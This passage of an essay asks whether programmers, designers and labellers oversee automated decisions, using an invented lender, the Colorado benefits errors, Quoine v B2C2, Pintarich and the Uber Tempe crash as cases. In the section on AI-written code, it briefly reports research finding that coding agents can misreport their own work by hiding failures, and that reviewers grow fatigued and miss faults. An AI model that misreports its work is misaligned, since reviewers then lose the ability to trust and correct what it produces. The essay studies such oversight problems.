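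But even complete control over a process is different from taking part in it. A farmer who rigs a shotgun to fire whenever someone opens his barn door controls what happens there about as fully as anyone could. If the gun kills a child, he is to blame, partly because he arranged for it to fire without anybody looking to see who was there. It would be perverse for him to answer that there was a human in the loop because he had tied the string.

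### Degrees of influence

The best reply to both objections is that influence comes in degrees. The teacher has a little, the labeller perhaps a little more, and the designer who set the limit a great deal. A sensible test would count only people whose influence is above some threshold, which would exclude the teacher without excluding everyone who worked before run time. Züger and colleagues' definition is roughly a test of this kind, based on whether a person significantly affects the quality of decisions.

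A threshold for influence excludes the teacher. It is less effective at keeping the test from being trivial, because nearly every system has someone with a large upstream influence, who chose the limit, goal or rule that the software applies. A threshold low enough to admit the designer at this lender will also admit a designer at almost every other lender, so the test will again exclude almost nothing.

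Ranking people by their influence also gives some strange results. The designer's upper limit affects all 2,300 automatic refusals each month, while the loan officers decide 500 cases between them. By that measure, the designer is a more important human in the loop than any officer, and the lender could dismiss the officers without losing its most influential human. But an officer can notice something unusual in a file. The designer never sees the file, and her greater influence over applications in general doesn't make up for that.

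A designer who revises the limits every morning after reading the previous day's refusals is closer to the decisions than one who set them two years ago. There is no obvious point at which a designer becomes a participant, so it is hard to draw a sharp line. But that difficulty doesn't support counting the designer at the invented lender as a human in the loop, because she set her limit once and left it alone.

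Degrees of influence are much more useful for deciding who should pay. In many US states, courts divide fault between the parties to an accident by percentage, and a court could do something similar with a developer, a lender and a loan officer. A requirement for a human in the loop is harder to divide, because several people who each have a small share of influence don't add up to one person who can look at the loan file.

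### Moving liability to people outside the loop

Tschider's detailed proposal for US law addresses the influence of upstream people without treating them as overseers. She objects that a company can put a person beside an unsafe product and then blame that person when it causes harm. In her example, a factory agrees by contract to protect a robot maker against claims arising from someone's failure to follow the manual. If the manual tells a worker to supervise the robot and step in when it goes wrong, almost any accident can count as the worker's failure. Crootof and colleagues report a similar problem with cars. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's software turned off its autopilot less than a second before impact, leaving the driver in control too late to do anything useful.

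Tschider's remedy combines regulation in advance with lawsuits afterwards. Developers would have to design a product to a safety standard that assumes nobody will be available to supervise it. They could rely on a human only after showing that they had designed the system thoroughly for that person's use, including a reasonable way to spot dangerous malfunctions. They would also have to test their products and keep the design documents, including rejected designs, for at least ten years. Tschider uses "developer" to mean an organisation, so the people outside the loop would mostly be liable through their employers, and an individual programmer would not have to pay for a mistake in her code.

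Under Tschider's proposal, a business that licensed an AI system would have to investigate its risks, and would be responsible for any that it knowingly accepted. If it didn't investigate, it would be responsible for all of them. Ordinary users could be liable for reckless or deliberate harm, but not for carelessness. An injured person could sue for a breach of these duties, and Tschider would make it easier to win. In US cases about defective design, a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is difficult when the company holds all the information about how the product works.

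Tschider's case rests partly on the view that people in the loop cannot understand complex AI well enough to challenge it. That seems too pessimistic for lending. In the severance case that Züger and colleagues report, someone who knew about the payment could see that the loan was reasonable without understanding how the rating system worked, but they also needed the authority to act on that knowledge. Tschider accepts that people with special expertise can work well alongside AI, and a loan officer with enough time and authority might be one of them.

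The invented lender built its own model, so it would count as a developer. Before it could use its loan officers' 500 decisions as evidence of safety, it would have to show that the officers' screens and training allowed them to catch mistakes. For the 2,300 automatic refusals, it would have to defend its limits, training data and tests on the assumption that nobody was watching, an assumption that would make no sense if building the system counted as watching it.

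The applicant at 0.23 might eventually receive compensation if she could show that the lender had neglected one of these duties and that this had caused her refusal. But she would first have to find out that something had gone wrong. The lender would also have no more reason than before to let a loan officer read her file.

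## Programmers: whether judgement written into code is oversight

Programmers have a better claim to be overseeing a system than most others who build it, because software applies their instructions to every case exactly as written. In 1960, two prominent figures in early computing debated in the journal *Science* how much control this gives a programmer.

### Wiener and Samuel on machines and their makers

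The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he objected to a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

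Wiener's main example was checkers. The simplest checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and how freely they can move, and plays whichever move has the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out which weights would have best fitted the wins in its earlier games, then plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control".

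Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand everything a machine did, given long enough. He worried that they would understand it too late, like a driver who reacts to a wall after hitting it. He also thought that the power to stop a machine was not enough. Patients with one kind of ataxia have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the machines off on any day but, like the open-loop cruise control on a hill, he lacked the information to know that he should.

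Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he makes three claims:

- A machine has no will of its own.
- Unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".
- Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules that the programmer specified.

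Samuel was not writing about humans in the loop. To use his view to argue that a programmer counts as one, we would also have to assume that a person oversees a machine whenever it carries out her intentions.

Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That view is easier to defend than Samuel's own from 1960, because people can put a stupidity into a machine without intending to.

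### Mistakes in code

Suppose the programmer at the invented lender types 0.20 where the designers had specified 0.22. The software now refuses everyone who scores above 0.20, including people whose files a loan officer should have read. The machine is working correctly, and its output follows from what people put in. But nobody intended to refuse those people, so Samuel's claim about intentions is false here. The programmer is to blame for the mistake, but she can't have been overseeing the refusals it caused, because she doesn't know she made it.

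Programmers made mistakes like this on a large scale in Colorado, in the benefits system that included a question about whether applicants were beggars. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers turning federal and state benefits law into code put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer, based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Others stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems and prevented households from counting telephone bills as an expense. Some rules were too generous, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who worked less than the law required.

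Citron estimates that the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in this period, and she cites a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month. State auditors found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41 per cent of a sample of Medicaid cases. Colorado owed the federal government about $10.9 million for food stamps it had wrongly issued. These figures cover the whole system, and some of the errors may have come from staff entering the wrong facts, so programmers can't fairly be blamed for all of them.

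Citron argues that the programmers changed the law, because people routinely alter a rule when they translate it from ordinary language into code. She doesn't accuse them of doing so deliberately. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems more often to mistake or inattention than to intent. This counts against Samuel's view, because the cancer patients lost their insurance under a policy that neither the legislature nor the programmers had chosen.

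American law distinguishes between making a general rule and deciding one person's case. An agency that makes a rule generally has to let the public take part, while an agency that takes away someone's benefits must give that person notice and a chance to be heard. Citron thinks the programmers were making rules, that they lacked the authority and expertise to do so, and that outsiders could not see or debate the result. If she is right, the programmers acted somewhat like legislators, though unintentionally, and influenced every claim without taking part in deciding any of them.

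The programmers could also correct the system. Citron's evidence for many of the wrong rules comes from the notes that accompanied each correction. But corrections could be slow. The *Denver Post* reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but it was not corrected until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers typed in false information to make the system produce the right answers, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for getting round its faults. The caseworkers who could see that something was wrong with a case could not change the code, and the programmers did not see the cases.

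But a caseworker was not necessarily a reliable safeguard. Colorado's system had humans in the loop in the narrow sense, since caseworkers reviewed the computer's results and issued the final decisions, yet it still produced huge numbers of wrong decisions. Citron argues that people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The false information complicates this slightly, because somebody had to notice an error before finding a way round it. Perhaps caseworkers noticed the obvious errors but missed those that looked plausible.

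Samuel wrote of "the human programmer", as if each machine had one. He wrote his checkers program himself, but many people build a large system, and it can be hard to find anyone who understands the whole. In a case that the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, brought in Idaho, a lawyer questioned the people responsible for an automated system under oath. Each said that somebody else knew how it worked, and their answers eventually led in a circle. It is hard to say whose intentions such a system carries out.

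### Unforeseen cases and learned values

Correct code can also go wrong when it is applied to a case its author never considered. Suppose a programmer writes, as the bank has asked her to, that an applicant with no income cannot afford a loan. Two years later the code refuses a man who has a severance payment but no income, like the one in Züger and colleagues' interviews. In a sense the programmer meant the rule to cover everyone without an income, so Samuel could say that the refusal follows from her intentions. But she might well have made an exception for this man if somebody had asked her about him. Nobody did, because she had finished the work before he applied.

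A careful programmer can plan for surprises, for example by writing a rule that sends any application with a large recent deposit to a loan officer. That would be an improvement, but the officer, rather than the programmer, would be looking at the file, and the rule would catch only the kind of oddity the programmer had thought of.

Learned values are a harder test of Samuel's view, and his own checkers program used them. He specified which features of the board the program would consider and how it would adjust their weights, but he did not choose the final weights. However, he counted anything that followed from a programmer's intentions, by rules the programmer had specified, as carrying out those intentions. On this view, the weights indirectly carried out his intentions because his method produced them.

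The same answer would cover the lender's model, because programmers wrote the software that trained it. But if people intend everything that results from a procedure they wrote, no program could be a counterexample to Samuel's claim. The claim would hold whatever the programmer knew or wanted in a particular case.

If asked about the refusal, the programmer can explain the training procedure in full. She probably can't explain why the applicant scored 0.23 and not 0.21, and none of the code she wrote mentions anyone like the applicant. Wiener wrote in 1960 that such methods leave the designer without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Newer systems have widened this gap between what designers understand and what their machines do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that models which generate text and code have abilities that nobody explicitly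 programmed or expected, and that these abilities are unreliable and fail in new ways.

Samuel was right that people should not blame a computer for what they have built. In 1981 he complained of critics who were "flaying the computer for man's failings", and his real subject seems to have been responsibility. A programmer can be responsible for a learned model because she chose a method whose results she couldn't predict. But the fact that she couldn't predict them counts against treating her as the model's overseer, since an overseer needs to know what the system is doing.

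### Two court cases about automated acts

Courts sometimes need to find a state of mind behind a computer's actions. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software made thirteen extraordinary trades with nobody watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2 traded there through software that Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had designed almost alone. The software calculated its prices from other traders' offers and would have failed if there were none, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, another cryptocurrency. That was roughly 250 times the market rate at the time of the trades, which was about 0.04 bitcoin.

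On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program accordingly, and the program lost its supply of outside prices. Offers on the exchange dwindled. Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's fallback. B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, rather than the 12 or so it would have received at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

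Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a court may set aside a contract if one side made a mistake and the other side knew about it. It argued that the two customers had believed they were paying close to the market price. B2C2's software had no beliefs about anyone's mistakes, so the majority of the judges considered Boonen's state of mind when he programmed the fallback price. They asked whether he knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept that price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

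The majority decided that Boonen had no such knowledge and no such aim. He had put the price in mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority also doubted that there was a mistake of the right kind, since both sides' programs had worked as written and the customers had only been wrong about how the exchange would operate. They considered Boonen's knowledge in case they were wrong about this. Quoine lost on the contract claim.

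Samuel would have agreed with the court's reasoning. The court stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and that it would "do just what it was programmed to do". If nobody is present when a contract is made, it is sensible to use what the programmer knew to determine what the company knew.

WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the software, whereas the majority on appeal also counted anything he learned before the trades. He learned nothing until the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The court thought he would not have behaved this way if he had designed his software to exploit such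 a failure.

The court therefore attributed Boonen's knowledge to B2C2 without treating him as an overseer. He was unaware of the trades while they were happening and could do nothing about them. Quoine had asked the court to consider whether the traders would have agreed to the deal if they had met just beforehand, knowing all the facts. The majority called this artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the result. Quoine did intervene afterwards and had the technical means to reverse the trades, but the contract gave it no right to do so.

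In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the majority of another court, in Australia, looked for a mental process and found none. Pintarich, a taxpayer, owed tax and interest. An officer entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of the whole debt, including interest, and Pintarich paid it. The tax office later told him that he still owed the interest.

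Two of the three judges in the Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The letter appeared to express a conclusion, but the officer had not concluded that the tax office should give up the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. Justice Kerr disagreed. He pointed out that automated systems were increasingly making decisions without human mental processes, and thought the legal idea of a decision had to take account of this.

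The two courts answered different legal questions, and their approaches would treat the refusal at 0.23 very differently. A court following *Quoine* could ask what the lender's programmer knew when she wrote the comparison with 0.22, which might matter if the lender had set out to exclude people it had no right to exclude. A court that applied the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning literally might say that the lender had made no decision about the applicant, because nobody had reached a conclusion about her. Justice Kerr's discomfort is understandable, because that reasoning would leave the applicant no better off.

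Neither approach makes the programmer an overseer. In *Quoine* the court looked at the programmer's earlier state of mind because the law of mistake required it. In *Pintarich* somebody must have thought about the template's wording, but that was not a conclusion about one man's debt. If anything, the majority's test supports distinguishing a general instruction from a decision on a case, although the judges were interpreting the word "decision" and had no reason to consider oversight.

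*Quoine* may also be a poor guide to systems that learn. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes a deterministic algorithm as one that applies pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions. The lender's model always gives the same score for the same application, so it is deterministic in the Singapore court's sense. But no programmer wrote the values that produce the score, and a court that asked the lender's programmer what she knew about them might learn only that she knew how the training software worked. Repeatable output is therefore a weak reason to examine what a programmer knew. A better reason in Boonen's case was that he had chosen the number himself.

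### Code written by AI

Programmers can now leave much of the coding to AI agents. At the invented lender, a programmer might ask an agent to change how the software sorts applications. The agent plans the change, edits the code, runs some tests and presents the result. The programmer reads it and approves it or sends it back. If the lender's rules require her approval before any change goes into the product, she is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and so a human in the loop.

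The programmer is in the loop of the coding system, which takes a request for a change and produces new code, but her approval doesn't put her in the loop of lending.

Within the coding loop, a programmer who reviews a coding agent's work may be a better overseer than one who writes all the code herself, because people often miss their own mistakes. The reviewer did not write the code and can reject it, but how well she uses that power depends on how closely she reads the code.

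Mitchell and colleagues doubt that she will read it closely. They report research by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on separate pieces of a program. Developers also became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, and had trouble finding and fixing even simple faults. Experience did not always prevent these problems, for instance when a skilled developer used an agent to write in a programming language new to her.

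The mistyped limit shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent writes 0.20 instead of 0.22. Its tests check that the software approves an application at 0.10, sends one at 0.19 to a loan officer and refuses one at 0.25. The code passes all three. Only a test value between 0.20 and 0.22, or a programmer who compared the number with the specification, would catch the error.

Wiener's problem of speed also arises here, at an earlier stage, because an agent can produce plans, changes and messages faster than a reviewer can properly read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Agents can also report their own work misleadingly, for example by hiding failures, so a programmer who reads only the agent's summary may be checking an inaccurate description.

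The effects may get worse with time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues think coding agents have the same effect on programmers, who need to write and repair code to stay good at judging it. Their position paper draws on studies from many fields, and some of its evidence on coding comes from developers' accounts of their own work. It gives good reason to distrust routine approval, but it doesn't measure how many faults reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues also think better design would help, and suggest deliberate pauses, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating reviewers.

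AI-written code would also make the question in *Quoine* harder to answer. Boonen could tell the court why he had chosen 10 bitcoin. If an agent had suggested the number and he had approved it along with several hundred other lines of code, he might have had no view about it. A court could still ask what a reasonable person in his position would have known, but it would then be judging how carefully he ought to have read the code. That is a fair question about the coding loop, though he would still have been absent when the software sold the ether.

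## Product designers: goals, cut-offs and controls

Boonen chose his own fallback price, but most programmers type in numbers someone else chose. At the invented lender, the programmer wrote 0.22 because the designers had specified it. The designers also decided what the model's score should estimate and what a loan officer would see on her screen. These choices look more like judgements about applicants than the code does, because the designers made them while thinking about who should get a loan.

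Designers choose what the model predicts, which affects an applicant's score, and they set the cut-offs that determine what the software does with that score. They also choose the controls that staff have, and these determine whether anyone can notice a bad result and change it.

### What the system predicts

Before anyone can train a model to recognise an "unsound" loan, someone has to decide what unsound means. Suppose the designers tell the labellers to mark a file as unsound if the borrower ever missed a payment. A woman who paid two instalments late and then repaid everything would be marked unsound. If the designers had instead limited the label to loans that were never repaid, her file would have been marked sound, and a model trained on the same 50,000 files would have given people like her lower risk scores. Later applicants would not see which definition the designers had chosen.

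Designers often pick a target partly because it is easy to measure, and use it as a proxy, or stand-in, for the thing they care about. A well-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers used commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, which gave each patient a risk score, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

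The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them. In a made-up example, two patients are equally ill, but one's care will cost $10,000 next year and the other's will cost $6,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will still rank her as less in need of help. Her hospital could check the predictions against the bills and find no errors.

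Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This estimate is not a measured result of retraining the software on a new target. The study describes a product in use before 2019, and health software has changed since, but designers can make the same mistake with any kind of model.

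Whoever chose cost as the target may not have realised that the choice had anything to do with race. Researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with other evidence of how ill the patients were.

### Where the cut-offs lie

Suppose the lender's designers raise the upper cut-off from 0.22 to 0.25. In a typical month, 300 applications score between those two numbers. The software used to refuse them all, and now it sends them to loan officers, whose monthly caseload rises from 500 to 800. Automatic refusals fall from 2,300 to 2,000.

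The applicant who scored 0.23 is one of the 300. Her finances and score are the same as before, but somebody will now read her file before the lender decides, because of a choice made by a designer who had never heard of her.

Setting a cut-off also involves judging which mistakes matter more. If the model's estimates are right, between 75 and 78 per cent of the 300 applications are sound, so the old cut-off turned away about 230 good borrowers a month to avoid about 70 bad loans. That could make business sense if a bad loan loses more than about three times what a good one earns. This is a human judgement, perhaps a careful one, but it concerns the 300 as a group. The designer does not know which 230 are sound, and the only way to find out before lending is for somebody to look at the applications one at a time.

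Citron's distinction between making a rule and deciding a case, which she drew for Colorado's programmers, applies here too. The designer has a stronger claim than the programmers to be making a rule, because she meant to make one and it was her job. But her rule still determines how the lender treats a class of people without anyone considering any of them individually.

Moving the cut-off can also affect applicants who would get a human decision either way. Suppose the loan officers have 250 hours a month to read files, which gives them half an hour each for 500 files. If the move raises the number to 800 and no staff are added, they have less than 19 minutes for each. The applicant at 0.20 still gets a human decision, but a more hurried one.

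Users sometimes set the cut-off themselves. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes border police who use software to estimate, from airline records and social media, how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals. Individual officers decide how high the probability must be before they check someone. They also meet the people their cut-off affects, so they are much closer to the decision than the lender's designer.

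Even so, Wagner doubts that border guards exercise much judgement. He notes that, according to Frontex, the EU's border agency, they have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He also thinks they are highly unlikely to ignore a lead from the system, although in theory they are free to.

### What users can see and override

Under the original cut-off, the loan officers cannot reverse the rejection of the applicant at 0.23, because the designers gave them a screen that lists only the middle band. Choices about screens, warnings and overrides matter most when designers rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, as Uber did when it tested self-driving cars in Arizona.

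At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

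The car, a Volvo, came from the factory with a system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Uber's engineers had set this system to switch off whenever their own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes couldn't prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

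Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

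The designers had also limited the software's use of the brakes. If avoiding a collision required the car to slow by more than 7 metres per second squared, the software held off braking for one second. This allowed time to rule out a false alarm and for the operator to take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began. If the danger remained, the software braked at up to the 7-metre limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. On that stretch of road, the car could brake about 30 per cent harder than the software's limit.

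The last six seconds went like this:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins the one-second delay, with no alert | Still looking down |
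| 1 | Holds off braking | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The limit of 7 metres per second squared was a cut-off, like the lender's 0.22. The software could brake for itself if the braking needed was within the limit, and otherwise it left the emergency to Vasquez. The lender's designers at least had applications in the middle band appear on an officer's screen, whereas Uber's designers passed the hardest cases to Vasquez without telling her when one arose.

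Vasquez had the power to prevent the crash, because she could take control at any moment by steering or braking. The NTSB found that she had a clear view and enough street lighting, and it calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. But Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. However, LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

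When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg and needed roughly two seconds of hard braking to stop. An operator who relied on the system to tell her when to act could not have stopped the car in time.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much anyone could have done. Wagner cites research in which people typically took around 10 seconds to regain basic control of a self-driving car and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. On those figures, even 5.6 seconds would have been too short. The NTSB's estimate is more persuasive for this crash, because it was based on the actual road and a driver who was already watching. Uber also told its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should have removed much of the delay.

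It is less clear that a person can keep this up for a whole shift. The NTSB said people are very poor at watching automation for failures and become less attentive as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Uber used to put two people in each self-driving car, one to watch the road and the other to follow the car's planned path on a laptop and make notes. In autumn 2017 it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. This made note-taking easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one operator. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

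After the crash, Uber changed almost all of this. Its engineers moved their radar to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also brought back the second operator and installed a device that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, later software began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg altogether. The designers had considerable power to correct the system, but they could not use it when Herzberg crossed the road.

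### Blame for the nearest person

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, not Uber. In March 2019, a county attorney reviewing the case wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

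Vasquez was in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people may wrongly attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation. This can happen accidentally or intentionally. Wagner suspects that companies put drivers in self-driving cars partly to reassure the public and partly so that a specific person will be liable.

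The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. Vasquez had limited control in the last 1.2 seconds, but she had a good opportunity to act before then and missed it because she was not watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and the criminal case did not hold Uber responsible for either. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

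The Tempe designers were not overseeing the car that night and did not think they were. They had limited its automatic braking because they expected somebody else to be watching. Elish's idea can seem to support counting designers as humans in the loop, since that would direct attention to the people who shaped the system. But a court can hold designers or their employer responsible without counting them that way, and Tschider's proposals on liability would do so.

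### Control through the objective

The best case for counting designers as humans in the loop relies on control rather than blame. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), an article on American government, that officials who specify an algorithm's objective keep control of the algorithm. Somebody has to state in mathematical terms what a learning algorithm should predict or maximise, so it doesn't choose its own goal.

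Officials may have more control over an algorithm than over their staff. Suppose the head of a benefits office tells 100 caseworkers to put the neediest people first. Some will misunderstand her, and others will favour applicants they like. If she gives a model the same objective, the model applies it to every case, and she can change the objective for everyone at once. On this view, she has already exercised human judgement by setting the objective, and a person who reviews each result may only add inconsistency.

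Coglianese later wrote in *A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review essay on Huq's article, that the task is to make sure officials design such tools thoughtfully, test them adequately and audit them repeatedly. He also pointed out that biases in a learned model can, at least in principle, be corrected mathematically, while human biases can be very hard to remove.

The health software shows both the strength of this argument and a serious problem with it. Someone with authority over the target could have improved the ranking of many patients at once, which no number of attentive nurses could have done. But the designers presumably wanted to find the patients who most needed help, and they set the software to predict cost instead. It did predict cost, and in that sense they controlled it perfectly well. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient proxies which seem to work can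 be an important source of bias in many other settings.

Officials can replace a bad proxy, as Coglianese and Lehr could reply, but somebody first has to discover that it is bad, and specifying an objective does not help anyone discover that. The audits that Coglianese recommends might show it, but then the auditors would be providing the oversight, not the designer who wrote the objective and moved on to another project.

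Specifying the objective also leaves open how the model will meet it. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on automated decisions in the professions, compares learned models with older "expert systems". Engineers programmed those systems with rules, ideally taken from skilled specialists, whereas a learned model derives its rules from data.

Suppose the lender's model learns that a gap in salary payments is a sign of an unsound loan. This may be true on average and may improve the predictions, but it also raises the scores of people returning from parental leave. The designers never mentioned parental leave, and the model is meeting the objective they set, which was to predict unsound loans.

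How much this matters depends on the type of model. With a shallow decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, the designers could read the rule about salary gaps before release and remove it. They would then know a good deal about how the lender would treat people in general, but not about any one person. With a neural network, whose rules are spread over a very large number of values, they might learn of the problem only if someone thought to compare results for people who had taken leave with results for everyone else. Retraining adds to the uncertainty because a new model may give the same applicant a different score, so the same cut-off of 0.22 may divide people differently.

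Coglianese and Lehr have a good argument that officials can remain in charge of an automated system, which is close to what the EU expert group called human-in-command. Their argument gives weaker support to the claim that anyone has examined a particular result. An official can be in charge of a benefits model without knowing that it has just rejected someone who should have qualified.

Designers can address this by making results easier to challenge. *Shaping Our Tools* recommends "contestable" systems, meaning ones whose results people can dispute, and argues that designers must build this in deliberately. The EU AI Act similarly requires the designers of certain systems to make human oversight possible. At the lender, a designer could add a link to each refusal letter that sends the application to a loan officer, together with the main reasons for the score. If the applicant at 0.23 used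 it, somebody would read her file for the first time. The lender would still have to give that officer enough time to read it properly and the authority to reverse the refusal.

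## Labellers: whether teaching a model is overseeing it

Programmers and designers write instructions that cover applicants in general. The 25 labellers at the invented lender work more like loan officers, judging one borrower's file at a time. That is a reason to count the labellers, but not programmers or designers, as humans in the loop. But the files belong to past borrowers, and the labellers' judgements affect a new applicant only through the model they are used to train.

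### How a label affects a score

Suppose a labeller opens the file of a past borrower whose salary stopped for three months. She marks it unsound, which the training software records as 1. The model, partway through its training, gives the same file a score of 0.30. The software measures the difference with a formula called log loss, averaged over all the files:

L = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

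Here N is the number of files (50,000), y is the labeller's mark, p is the model's score, and Σ adds up the results for every file. For this file the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If she had marked it sound, the loss would have been lower, at −ln 0.70 or about 0.36, because 0.30 is closer to 0 than to 1.

The software then works out which way to move each of the model's adjustable values to reduce the average loss. In logistic regression, a simple type of model, each value is a weight attached to one fact about the borrower, such as a gap in salary payments. This file pushes that weight up in proportion to y − p, which is 0.70, whereas a mark of 0 would have pushed it down in proportion to 0.30. One file has little effect, because its contribution to the average is divided by 50,000.

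Once training ends, the software no longer needs the marks. Two years later, an applicant reports a gap in her salary. The software multiplies her details by the weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. The labeller's mark has raised that score very slightly, though the labeller may have left the company by then.

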